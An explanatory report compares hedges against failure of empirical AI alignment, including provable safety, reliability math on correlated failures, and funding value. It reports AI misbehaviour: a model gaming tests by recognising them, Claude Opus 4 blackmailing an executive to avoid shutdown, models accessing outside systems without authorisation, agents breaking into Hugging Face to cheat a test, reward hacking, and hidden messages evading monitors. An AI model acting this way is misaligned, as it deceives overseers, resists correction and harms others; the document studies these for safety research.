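# Hedges against the failure of empirical AI alignment: provable safety and its alternatives compared

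## What could fail in today's alignment methods, and what a hedge is for

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act on the aims their developers intend. A misaligned system acts on some other aim, perhaps because it learned the wrong one or a crude stand-in for the right one. Most alignment work on today's large language models is empirical. Developers train a model to behave well, test its behaviour, and use interpretability methods to try to read what its neural network is computing from the network's internal activity.

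These methods may turn out to be enough. A funder who doubts this can pay for a hedge, a line of work that would be valuable mainly if the empirical methods fail. There are five main candidates. Provable safety, also known as guaranteed safe AI, aims to prove mathematically that a system meets a safety specification, relative to a model of the world. AI control surrounds a model with safeguards meant to hold even if the model is misaligned. Agent foundations research uses mathematics and philosophy to work out what agents, goals, trust and concepts are. A slowdown is a law, treaty or agreement that delays or caps the development of more capable AI. A non-agentic system is an AI built to predict or explain without pursuing goals of its own.

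### How developers align models now

In pretraining, the first stage, a neural network (a huge set of adjustable numbers) learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. Engineers do not write the resulting abilities by hand. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) introduces newcomers to the field by describing models as "grown, not built". Nobody chooses which habits the network learns along with grammar and chemistry, and developers assume that later training can override the bad ones.

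That later training uses feedback. David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University, explains in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* (2026) that the procedure strengthens the network's connections when an answer is right and weakens them when it is wrong, billions of times over. The feedback comes from people comparing answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), from a model applying written principles, or from automatic checks such as whether a program runs. Developers assume that the feedback matches what they want and that good behaviour carries over to situations the training never contained. Sometimes a model finds a way to score well without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking.

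Developers also use behavioural tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence: fixed sets of test tasks, monitoring of real use, and auditor agents, which are AI systems that repeatedly alter a task to see whether the model being tested will misbehave. No one can put a model in every situation it might meet, so all three sources provide only samples, and relying on them assumes that the model acts the same way in situations no one has observed.

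Interpretability is supposed to help with that gap. Its simplest tool is the linear probe. A researcher records the network's activity on examples that have some property, such as harmful intent, and on examples that lack it, then fits a simple classifier to tell the two apart. More ambitious tools try to break all of the activity into meaningful parts. Both approaches work only if whatever matters for safety leaves a trace that people can read. Developers also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which is easier to inspect but covers only what the model writes down.

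Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* combines these steps into a loop. The developer audits the model several times during training, using many methods in parallel. If an audit finds a sign of misalignment, the developer looks for the likely cause, rewinds training as far as necessary and tries again. The loop ends when the audits find no further signs, but monitoring after release can restart it.

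The final assurance is therefore an absence of warning signs, and it is only as good as the checks behind it. Under an arrangement of November 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research works inside OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Apollo will examine four claims, all of which have to be true: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

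### Visible, hidden and late failure

How useful a hedge is depends on how the empirical methods fail. The three kinds of failure below are meant only for comparing hedges and are not an established classification in the literature.

A visible failure of alignment methods is one that developers can see, in tests or in incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests whose instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Visible failures can still take months to find. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but the fourth, from January 2026, came to light only in August. A wider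 scan of some 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

A hidden failure is one where the methods appear to work but do not. The closest documented example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers then found the direction in the network's internal activity associated with test awareness, subtracted it, and measured a rate of roughly 8%. This figure is imprecise because the subtraction removed only part of the awareness and can have side effects of its own. Without this second measurement, the researchers would have seen only the 0% rate, and the failure would have stayed hidden.

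Late failure means the methods work on present models but stop working on more capable ones. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email system, where it could read that an executive was having an affair and planned to take the model offline. The model threatened to reveal the affair, and across such scenarios the blackmail rate reached 96%. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* (2026), Anthropic traced the behaviour to pretraining text that shows AI as evil and bent on survival, which the feedback training had failed to correct. Nearly all of that training was RLHF on chats, and it included no examples of a model using tools as an agent. It had been sufficient while people mostly chatted with models, but it was no longer sufficient once models became agents.

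A failure can be of more than one kind. The blackmail was a late failure, but it was visible because it turned up in a test, so Anthropic could work on it. People worry most about late failures that are also hidden.

### Why researchers take failure seriously

Much of the hope for catching hidden failures rested on interpretability, particularly sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activity as a few active "features" from a large dictionary, each meant to stand for one concept. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these features helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised in ways absent from the detector's training data. Ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly. A detector built on a single feature could not fit its training examples. One using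 about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probes on the new disguises, and retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders. They wrote that one negative result would not have led them to do this, but others were appearing at the same time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) matched the autoencoders' apparent successes with simple baselines. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered 9% of those features.

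By December 2025 the DeepMind team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, which it described as still far out of reach. Its "pragmatic" replacement starts from a concrete safety problem, tries the simplest tool first, and measures success on a task with a checkable answer. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has since made a similar shift, from fully explaining networks toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because current safety work needs the help. The drawback for hedging is that partial tools can find a hidden problem, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, but cannot show that there is none. Among interpretability results, only a complete account of the network might have done that.

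Lindsey's other reason concerns the chain of thought. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is late failure in progress, because a check that worked on one generation of models is weakening on the next.

Passing a safety screen also does not establish that training data is safe. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) showed that data can pass a safety monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned. However, the experiment was one-sided by design, nobody deployed the resulting models, and screening is one defence among several.

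OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in testing. Models may easily recognize a test environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation, and evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be sufficient for the next. There may be little time to find replacements. In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported on how fast AI is accelerating AI research. Afterward, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, spoke of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #194*, 2026). Mowshowitz thought many people had moved their forecasts too far.

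### The case that the empirical methods will suffice

*Putting up Bumpers* makes the most direct argument on this side. It concedes that nobody will have a proper theory of alignment in time but argues that developers can do without one, because catching misalignment is easier than understanding it. If a developer runs half a dozen largely independent checks, a misaligned model can get past them all only by keeping its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its readable internal activity and by telling real opportunities from many staged ones, all without being much cleverer than the people checking its work. The essay, written at the time of Claude 3.7, reports that thorough testing before release might have caught essentially every natural case of misalignment seen by then. The later Sonnet 4.5 episode arguably fits this argument, since one check broke and another exposed the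 failure.

Known failures have also proved fixable. According to Tech Times' *Anthropic Says 'Evil AI' Narratives Influenced Claude's Blackmail Behavior in Early Tests* (2026), Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in its tests. Training on examples of good behaviour alone did little, but training that also conveyed the reasons for behaving well did much more. This is encouraging because reasons should carry over to new situations better than examples do.

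Tools for inspecting a model's internals are improving too, even without the grand theory. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to put internal activity into words and another to reconstruct the activity from those words. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026), a critic's reply, argues that the component writing the descriptions can produce accounts of thoughts the model never had. The Anthropic team corroborated its audit findings by independent methods, which answers the objection for those cases, but it still applies to routine monitoring, where nobody will check every description independently.

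The old ambition may still be achievable. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most individual neurons in large models have one main, understandable job. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), he could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in the early model GPT-2 XL in 2023, and he now finds a single main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), warns against comparing such numbers directly with the old ones. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, objects that individually harmless neurons could still combine into a dangerous plan. However, Nanda does not think a complete picture is necessary. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview, he expects that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help people get by, if other techniques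 fill the gaps.

All this is decent evidence about visible failure, and some evidence about hidden failure in models of roughly human ability. Beyond that level, *Putting up Bumpers* expects trouble. Its loop of auditing and retraining might never finish, or might end with a model that evades the checks in ways no human tester thought of. Each pass also selects slightly for models whose problems the checks miss. The essay's answer is that well-aligned AI systems will by then be doing much of the safety research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) is the first real support for that hope. Claude, working autonomously, found fixes for all ten categories of alignment failure it worked on, without degrading the models' capabilities. But the ten categories came from public benchmarks, so someone had already noticed each problem and found a way to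 measure it, which no one has done for a hidden failure.

The disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but within reach of its approaches, while things look grim for everyone to someone who thinks the problems are well beyond that reach. No experiment on present models settles which view is right, and this is the main reason to consider hedges.

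### A hedge and a layer

Much good safety work adds a layer, an extra safeguard that lowers everyday risk, rather than a hedge. For example, the probes in Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) detect an internal signal of reward hacking in real time. They address a real problem: in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on a test. Such probes are worth having as a layer. But if the empirical methods fail because dangerous models no longer leave signals that probes can read, these probes fail along with the other methods. That condition is a failure mode, meaning a condition under which a safety method has a real chance of not providing safety. It is also a common cause, because it defeats several methods together.

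A funder should therefore judge a hedge only by how it performs in worlds where the main methods failed. A hedge's conditional success chance, *q*, is the probability that it works given that the empirical methods have failed. Suppose, for illustration, that the empirical methods succeed in 80 futures out of 100. A monitor that prevents many accidents in those 80 but does nothing in the other 20 is a useful safeguard but has no value as a hedge. A treaty that is burdensome in the 80 but averts disaster in 5 of the other 20 has a *q* of 5 in 20, or 25%.

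The same piece of work can count as both. *Putting up Bumpers* notes that its programme and AI control will need some of the same monitoring, although control assumes the model may be arbitrarily misaligned, while the bumpers respond to evidence of how aligned it is. A hedge must already be running to help with a hidden failure, because no one will know to start it. After a visible failure, people know they need something else and may have time to adopt it.

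Whether a hedge is already running depends largely on its safety tax, which is the money, time or performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. Developers have little reason to accept a high tax while the empirical methods seem to work, though they sometimes accept a moderate one. HuffPost Greece reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and its alignment standards first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution that no incident had prompted. The delay is for improving methods the company already uses. A hedge that changes how developers build models, or whether they may build them, would presumably impose a much higher tax than a six-week delay.

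## How to measure a hedge's independence and its value per dollar

A hedge's chance *q* of working when the methods it backs up have failed is low if it tends to fail for the same reasons they do. Reliability engineers have studied this problem for about fifty years, mostly in nuclear plants and aircraft. They have a simple formula for it and some discouraging experimental results.

### Stacked safeguards and shared causes

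OpenAI and Google DeepMind both appeal to defence in depth, which is stacking several protections so that a system stays safe when some of them fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much this depends on the protections failing independently. A single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time are individually less reliable, but if they fail independently, all ten fail together only once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the risk is 10%, and nine of the ten techniques add nothing.

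Real safeguards fall somewhere between these extremes. The usual way to describe the middle is the beta-factor model, which K.N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university teaching slides, define β as the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the other components. Two pressure sensors can break separately, for example, but a blockage in the pipe that feeds both of them will disable them together. If each of two methods fails with probability p, then

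P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

The term βp is the probability of a common-cause failure, and the squared term is the probability that both methods fail separately. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the total is 0.01 + 0.0081 = 0.0181, less than twice the 0.01 expected under independence. With ten methods, the probability that all ten fail separately is negligible, but the shared term stays at 0.01, so the stack fails about once in a hundred cases instead of once in ten billion.

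Most of the methods in that stack barely reduce the risk. Going from two methods to three cuts it from 0.0181 to 0.0107, but the remaining seven together remove only another 0.0007. Halving β would halve the full stack's risk. After the first two or three safeguards, a developer gains more by adding one that fails for different reasons than by adding more of the same kind.

Dividing the formula by p gives the chance that the second method fails given that the first has failed. Subtracting that chance from 1 gives the second method's *q*. In the table below, every method fails 10% of the time on its own, so they would all score the same in ordinary testing.

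| β | Two methods both fail | Ten methods all fail | *q* of the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0000000001 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.0181 | 0.01 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.0525 | 0.05 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 0.0901 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0% |

Engineers get β from failure records, expert judgement or checklists. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has 37 questions on topics such as physical separation and staff training. It gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the control computers and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. An older checklist from 1987 goes as high as 30% for equipment that gets the worst answer on every item. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the IEC questions are ambiguous and the scores somewhat arbitrary. These complaints come from a field where an international project has collected data on common cause failures since 1994,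 and AI safety has nothing comparable.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The obvious way to lower β is to have different people build the safeguards without talking to each other. Software engineers tried this with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run on the same input, and the majority answer wins. By the mid-1980s, two separately written programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310, and Swedish railways ran a similar pair in the Gothenburg area, where the signals turned red if they disagreed. The mathematical case for very high reliability depended on separately written programs failing independently.

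John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1984 and published the full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working under instructions not to discuss the project with each other, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for a hypothetical anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that no common test would filter out shared mistakes. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared every answer with that of a heavily tested reference program.

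Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such coincidences, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. The shared mistakes appeared at both universities, so being taught together does not explain them.

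Some of these mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong at the limited precision the programs used. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of the two. Programs also failed on the same input when their faults looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. Knight and Leveson concluded that these failures were linked by what the programs had to compute for that input, not by any particular faulty line.

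Redundancy still helped a good deal. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed on about one. Some groups of three, however, did worse than some single programs.

The pattern also fits the beta-factor model only loosely. In the model, a common cause always makes every component fail, but most of the coincident failures in the experiment involved two, three or four of the 27 programs. So the floor of 0.01 for ten methods is too pessimistic if a typical common cause makes only some of them fail.

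Supporters of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected. They called the students' working process casual and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate, and they pointed to a more disciplined UCLA experiment that had found very few identical faults. In 1990, Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than any for which UCLA had published failure rates. They also noted that UCLA's published papers contained no test of independence. Counting identical faults would not have shown whether the programs failed independently, since different faults can make programs fail on the same input. UCLA's 64-page specification also dictated the algorithms, which left the programs little room to differ.

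The best evidence against the critics is a separate experiment led by NASA, in which 20 programs from four universities also did not fail independently. Eckhardt and colleagues report it in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team.

AI coding agents have made the original experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs there were 429 coincident failures, against 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Using tools from different companies helped surprisingly little. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different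 tools in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The usual mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Majority voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. About 68% of the possible trios had no failures, compared with 56% of the single programs. The other trios failed on about 416 inputs on average, and never on more than 419. Voting protected a trio from a single bad program, even the worst, which failed 10,469 times on its own, but not from a mistake that two of its members shared.

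People often blame the common specification for results like these. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults in their experiment came from the specification, which had already been debugged in earlier use. The cause matters for hedges because a clearer specification can prevent failures caused by ambiguity but not those caused by the difficulty of the problem.

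### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that difficulty alone is enough to make programs fail together. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

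where E is the average and Var is the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty differs from one input to another. Independence would give (E[θ])² alone. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which hardly ever happens in real problems. So even programmers who have had no contact at all should expect their programs to fail together more often than chance. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a small example with five inputs in which an average program fails 0.58% of the time. Independence predicts that two programs fail together with probability 0.0000336. The correct figure is 0.0037, about 110 times higher.

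The same mathematics applies to alignment, with possible worlds in place of inputs. Suppose that alignment is manageable in 90% of worlds, where any given method fails 2% of the time, and very hard in the other 10%, where any given method fails 82% of the time. Each method then fails 10% of the time overall. Two methods both fail 6.8% of the time, even if they share no components and their teams have never met. Once one has failed, the other works only 32% of the time, because the failure is strong evidence that alignment is very hard. In the beta-factor formula, this is a β of about two thirds, far above any value on an engineer's checklist.

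A method that fails half the time in both easy and hard worlds has five times the overall failure rate of the previous method, but it is the better hedge, with a *q* of 50%. Dung and Mai similarly argue that research should often favour techniques whose failures have little correlation with those of the leading methods, even over techniques that fail less often.

Separate teams are not the only way to get diversity. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methodologies. Each methodology has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes

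P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methodologies. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative. If the inputs that are hard for methodology A are easy for methodology B, the pair does better than it would if their failures were independent, as Littlewood notes in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. Negative covariance is a theoretical possibility, and achieving it takes more than superficial variety. Ron and colleagues conclude that changing the coding tool, the model and the programming language did not amount to using a different methodology in this sense.

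For a funder, another interpretability team is rather like another student working from the same specification. A treaty or a mathematical proof is more like a different methodology, which makes low covariance plausible but does not establish it.

### From independence to value per dollar

To compare hedges, a funder also needs to know how likely each kind of failure is and how much difference the money makes. Let F_k be one kind of failure of the empirical methods, such as hidden failure, and P(F_k) its probability. Let Δq_k be the amount by which the extra money raises the hedge's chance of working if that failure happens. The value of the money is then

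V = Σ_k P(F_k) × Δq_k

V is the probability that the extra money turns a failure of the empirical methods into a success. Dividing V by the number of extra dollars gives the value per dollar. A failure can be both late and hidden, so the funder has to assign each possible world to only one kind of failure to avoid counting some worlds twice in the sum.

Suppose the empirical methods fail with probability 0.3, and there is only one kind of failure. Hedges A and B cost the same, and neither would exist without the funder's money, so Δq equals *q*. Hedge A works in 60% of all worlds but in only 10% of the worlds where the empirical methods fail, so it adds 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 to the overall probability of success. Hedge B works in 12% of worlds whether or not the empirical methods fail, so it adds 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.036. B adds more even though A works five times as often overall, because nearly all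 of A's successes come in worlds where the empirical methods also work. B would still be the better buy at any cost below 1.2 times A's.

P(F) doesn't affect this ranking. An optimist who puts it at 0.05 gets 0.005 for A and 0.006 for B, and a pessimist who puts it at 0.4 gets 0.04 and 0.048. B's figure is 1.2 times A's in both cases. So people who disagree strongly about how likely alignment is to fail can still agree on which hedge to fund, provided they agree about *q*.

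People with different estimates of P(F) will disagree about how much to spend on hedges, because the money could instead go to improving the empirical methods. The risk that remains after both the empirical methods and the hedge is P(F) × (1 − *q*). With P(F) at 0.3 and *q* at 12%, cutting P(F) by one percentage point removes 0.0088 of risk, while raising *q* by one point removes 0.003. Money spent on the hedge therefore has to raise *q* by about three points for every point it could have taken off P(F), or by nearly eighteen for an optimist who puts P(F) at 0.05.

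With several kinds of failure, the weights can reverse the ranking. Suppose hedge A works in 25% of visible failures and never in hidden ones, perhaps because nobody would adopt it without a warning, while B works in 12% of both. The total P(F) stays at 0.3:

| P(visible failure) | P(hidden failure) | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.045 | 0.036 |

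A is the better hedge if visible failures make up more than 48% of all failures. Two funders who agree on everything about A and B except this share could reasonably make opposite choices.

The Δ in the formula also matters, because a large, mature programme may have a high *q* that another million dollars would barely change, while a neglected one may have a low *q* that the same million could double. Software testing shows how steeply returns can fall. Littlewood and colleagues explain that debugging tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults found would each show up about once in 5,000 years.

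This can make a second, different method worth its price even when it is not very good. In one experiment with professional programmers, adding a second version prevented about 70% of the failures the first would have had alone. Two versions might cost twice as much as one, but making a single version that reliable might have cost more. Littlewood and colleagues do not treat this as settled, and Knight and Leveson complained in 1990 that only one of the university experiments had compared N-version programming with other uses of the same resources, such as more testing. AI safety funders similarly have little evidence on how funding a second method compares with other uses of the same money.

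### The limits of the formula

Every probability in the formula is a judgement. High reliability is hard to measure even for ordinary software. To be 99% confident that a safety system fails no more than once in a thousand demands, an engineer has to see it handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability life-critical systems need, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace an experiment. A hedge against the failure of alignment may get only one real trial. A gap like the one between 0.030 and 0.036 is therefore well within the error of anybody's estimates. Gaps of five or ten times deserve more attention, as do rankings that stay the same under large changes in the inputs.

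A hedge can also be independent and nearly useless, because independence means only that it works as often in failure worlds as in other worlds. A research programme with a 1% chance of success in every world is independent, but its *q* is only 1%. In the earlier example, the method that failed half the time in every world was a better hedge than a second ordinary method, with a *q* of 50% against 32%. If it had succeeded in only 20% of worlds, it would have been worse. Dung and Mai are therefore right to say only that research should "often" favour uncorrelated techniques. They describe their own analysis of which alignment techniques fail together as exploratory.

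Finally, the values of different hedges do not add up. If two hedges each have a *q* of 12% and succeed independently, together they have a *q* of 22.6%, slightly less than the sum. If they succeed in exactly the same worlds, having both is no better than having one.

One hedge can also make another more valuable. The Gothenburg railway could tolerate an error in one of its two programs because any disagreement between them turned the signals red and trains could safely stop. Similarly, a method that exposes hidden failures raises the value of every hedge that people would adopt only after a warning, as long as there is something safe to fall back on.

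Keeping versions independent can also make mistakes harder to catch. Boeing considered separately written software for its 777 airliner but decided against it. Keeping the versions separate would have meant restricting communication between software and systems engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements.

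## The case for provable safety, and what its largest programme learned

Unlike a behavioural test, a mathematical proof covers every situation its assumptions allow, so it could still hold where testing has failed. In 2024, 17 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, grouped several proposals for using proofs this way under the name guaranteed safe AI. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed one of them with £59 million, then changed its plans halfway through.

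### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a provably safe system as having three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes. If a full proof is out of reach, the verifier can instead prove an upper limit on the probability of failure, but a long record of passed tests is not enough.

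Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI controls a small town's generators and makes one decision a minute. Supply and demand are both 100 megawatts (MW). According to the world model, demand rises by at most 2 MW a minute, and a simple backup controller can raise output by 5 MW a minute. The specification requires that demand never exceed supply by more than 6 MW, the most the town's battery can cover. The AI proposes to cut output by 3 MW to save fuel. At worst, demand rises by 2 MW in the same minute and the shortfall reaches 5 MW, which is within the limit. The backup could then take over and close the gap by at least 3 MW a minute, so the verifier approves the cut. A cut of 5 MW could leave a shortfall of 7 MW, so the verifier would block it.

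This world model sets a limit on how fast demand can rise rather than predicting demand, and it is correct as long as the true rate stays within that limit. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and some things that cannot. The verifier's job is also fairly easy, because it only has to show that the backup can still rescue the grid after the next step, not that the AI will behave well all year. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis that launched ARIA's programme, describes a design of this kind. If the verifier cannot approve an action in time, the backup takes over, and the proof from the previous step already shows that it can rescue the grid.

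A gatekeeper applies the same arrangement to much more capable AI. The AI cannot act on the world directly, and only outputs with a valid proof get through. Dalrymple wanted frontier AI to do much of the work of building gatekeepers. Models of roughly human ability would help experts write the world model and the specification, with people reviewing every change. Other models would search for proofs, and a special training process would turn a powerful model into a controller that is easy to verify. The specification could refer to harm directly, as in this example from the thesis, put into words:

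P(the AI's control harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing) < 1/10,000

### Why nobody has to trust the prover

Even a proof that took great ingenuity to find can be checked mechanically. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points to a checker for the proof language Metamath that takes only 300 lines of Python and can handle mainstream mathematics. Under the paper's proposal, AI may write the code and the proof but never the checker. People could use a proof from an AI far cleverer than themselves without trusting that AI, because no amount of intelligence makes it possible to prove something false.

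The main reason to consider provable safety as a hedge is that a proof checker's result depends only on the argument, not on how the model behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could pass alignment tests by recognising them, but recognising a proof checker would not help a model pass. A hidden failure of training would therefore not invalidate the proof.

A misaligned AI might still hide a message inside a plan that meets the specification. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) suggests also requiring a proof that no other plan meets it. The AI could then only give the one valid plan or decline to answer, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information.

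Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that proof is the only path to controllable AI. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find. This reasoning is sound for a completely described system, but it provides no method for finding the proof and does not cover attacks that the description leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would answer that the hardware needs proofs too, which makes the project much larger.

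Dalrymple and colleagues also make a more modest case for guaranteed safe AI, as one part of a portfolio. They expect its safety tax to fall over time, because developers could reuse a good specification and good verification tools on each new system but must repeat thorough testing every time. Proofs could also help rivals make agreements, because a government could check a certificate that another country's AI system meets an agreed standard, without trusting that country.

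### What the proof leaves out

A proof about a power grid is a proof about a mathematical description of the grid. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, illustrates the difference with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. But according to one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, and the proof covered none of the rest. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality.

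Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact, as in the grid example, and that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. A world model at least lets people inspect those assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for error. If the model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any given minute, a policy with a valid proof stays safe for *n* minutes with probability at least (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which is 99.4% for an hour, 87% for a day and 36% for a week. This decline is one reason the proposals combine proofs with short time horizons and a monitor that hands control to the backup when observations stop matching the model.

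That calculation treats errors in the model as random, but a misaligned AI could look for errors that make a harmful action appear harmless, so that the gatekeeper approves it. A hedge against misalignment therefore needs a world model that holds up against a clever adversary, which is a much higher standard than a well-meaning controller requires.

The argument over DNA synthesis machines shows how far apart the two sides are. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI to refuse to produce biological designs unless they were "provably safe for humans". Dickson objects that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann answers that a much cruder check would be enough. If none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, it cannot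 infect anyone, and testing that only requires modelling a tiny patch of cell membrane. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that it is beyond present capabilities. Commenting on Ammann's post, Omohundro suggests a simpler approach in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the proof shows only that the machine cannot make anything else. This is more feasible than the 2023 proposal because it proves much less and leaves the biology to the board's judgement.

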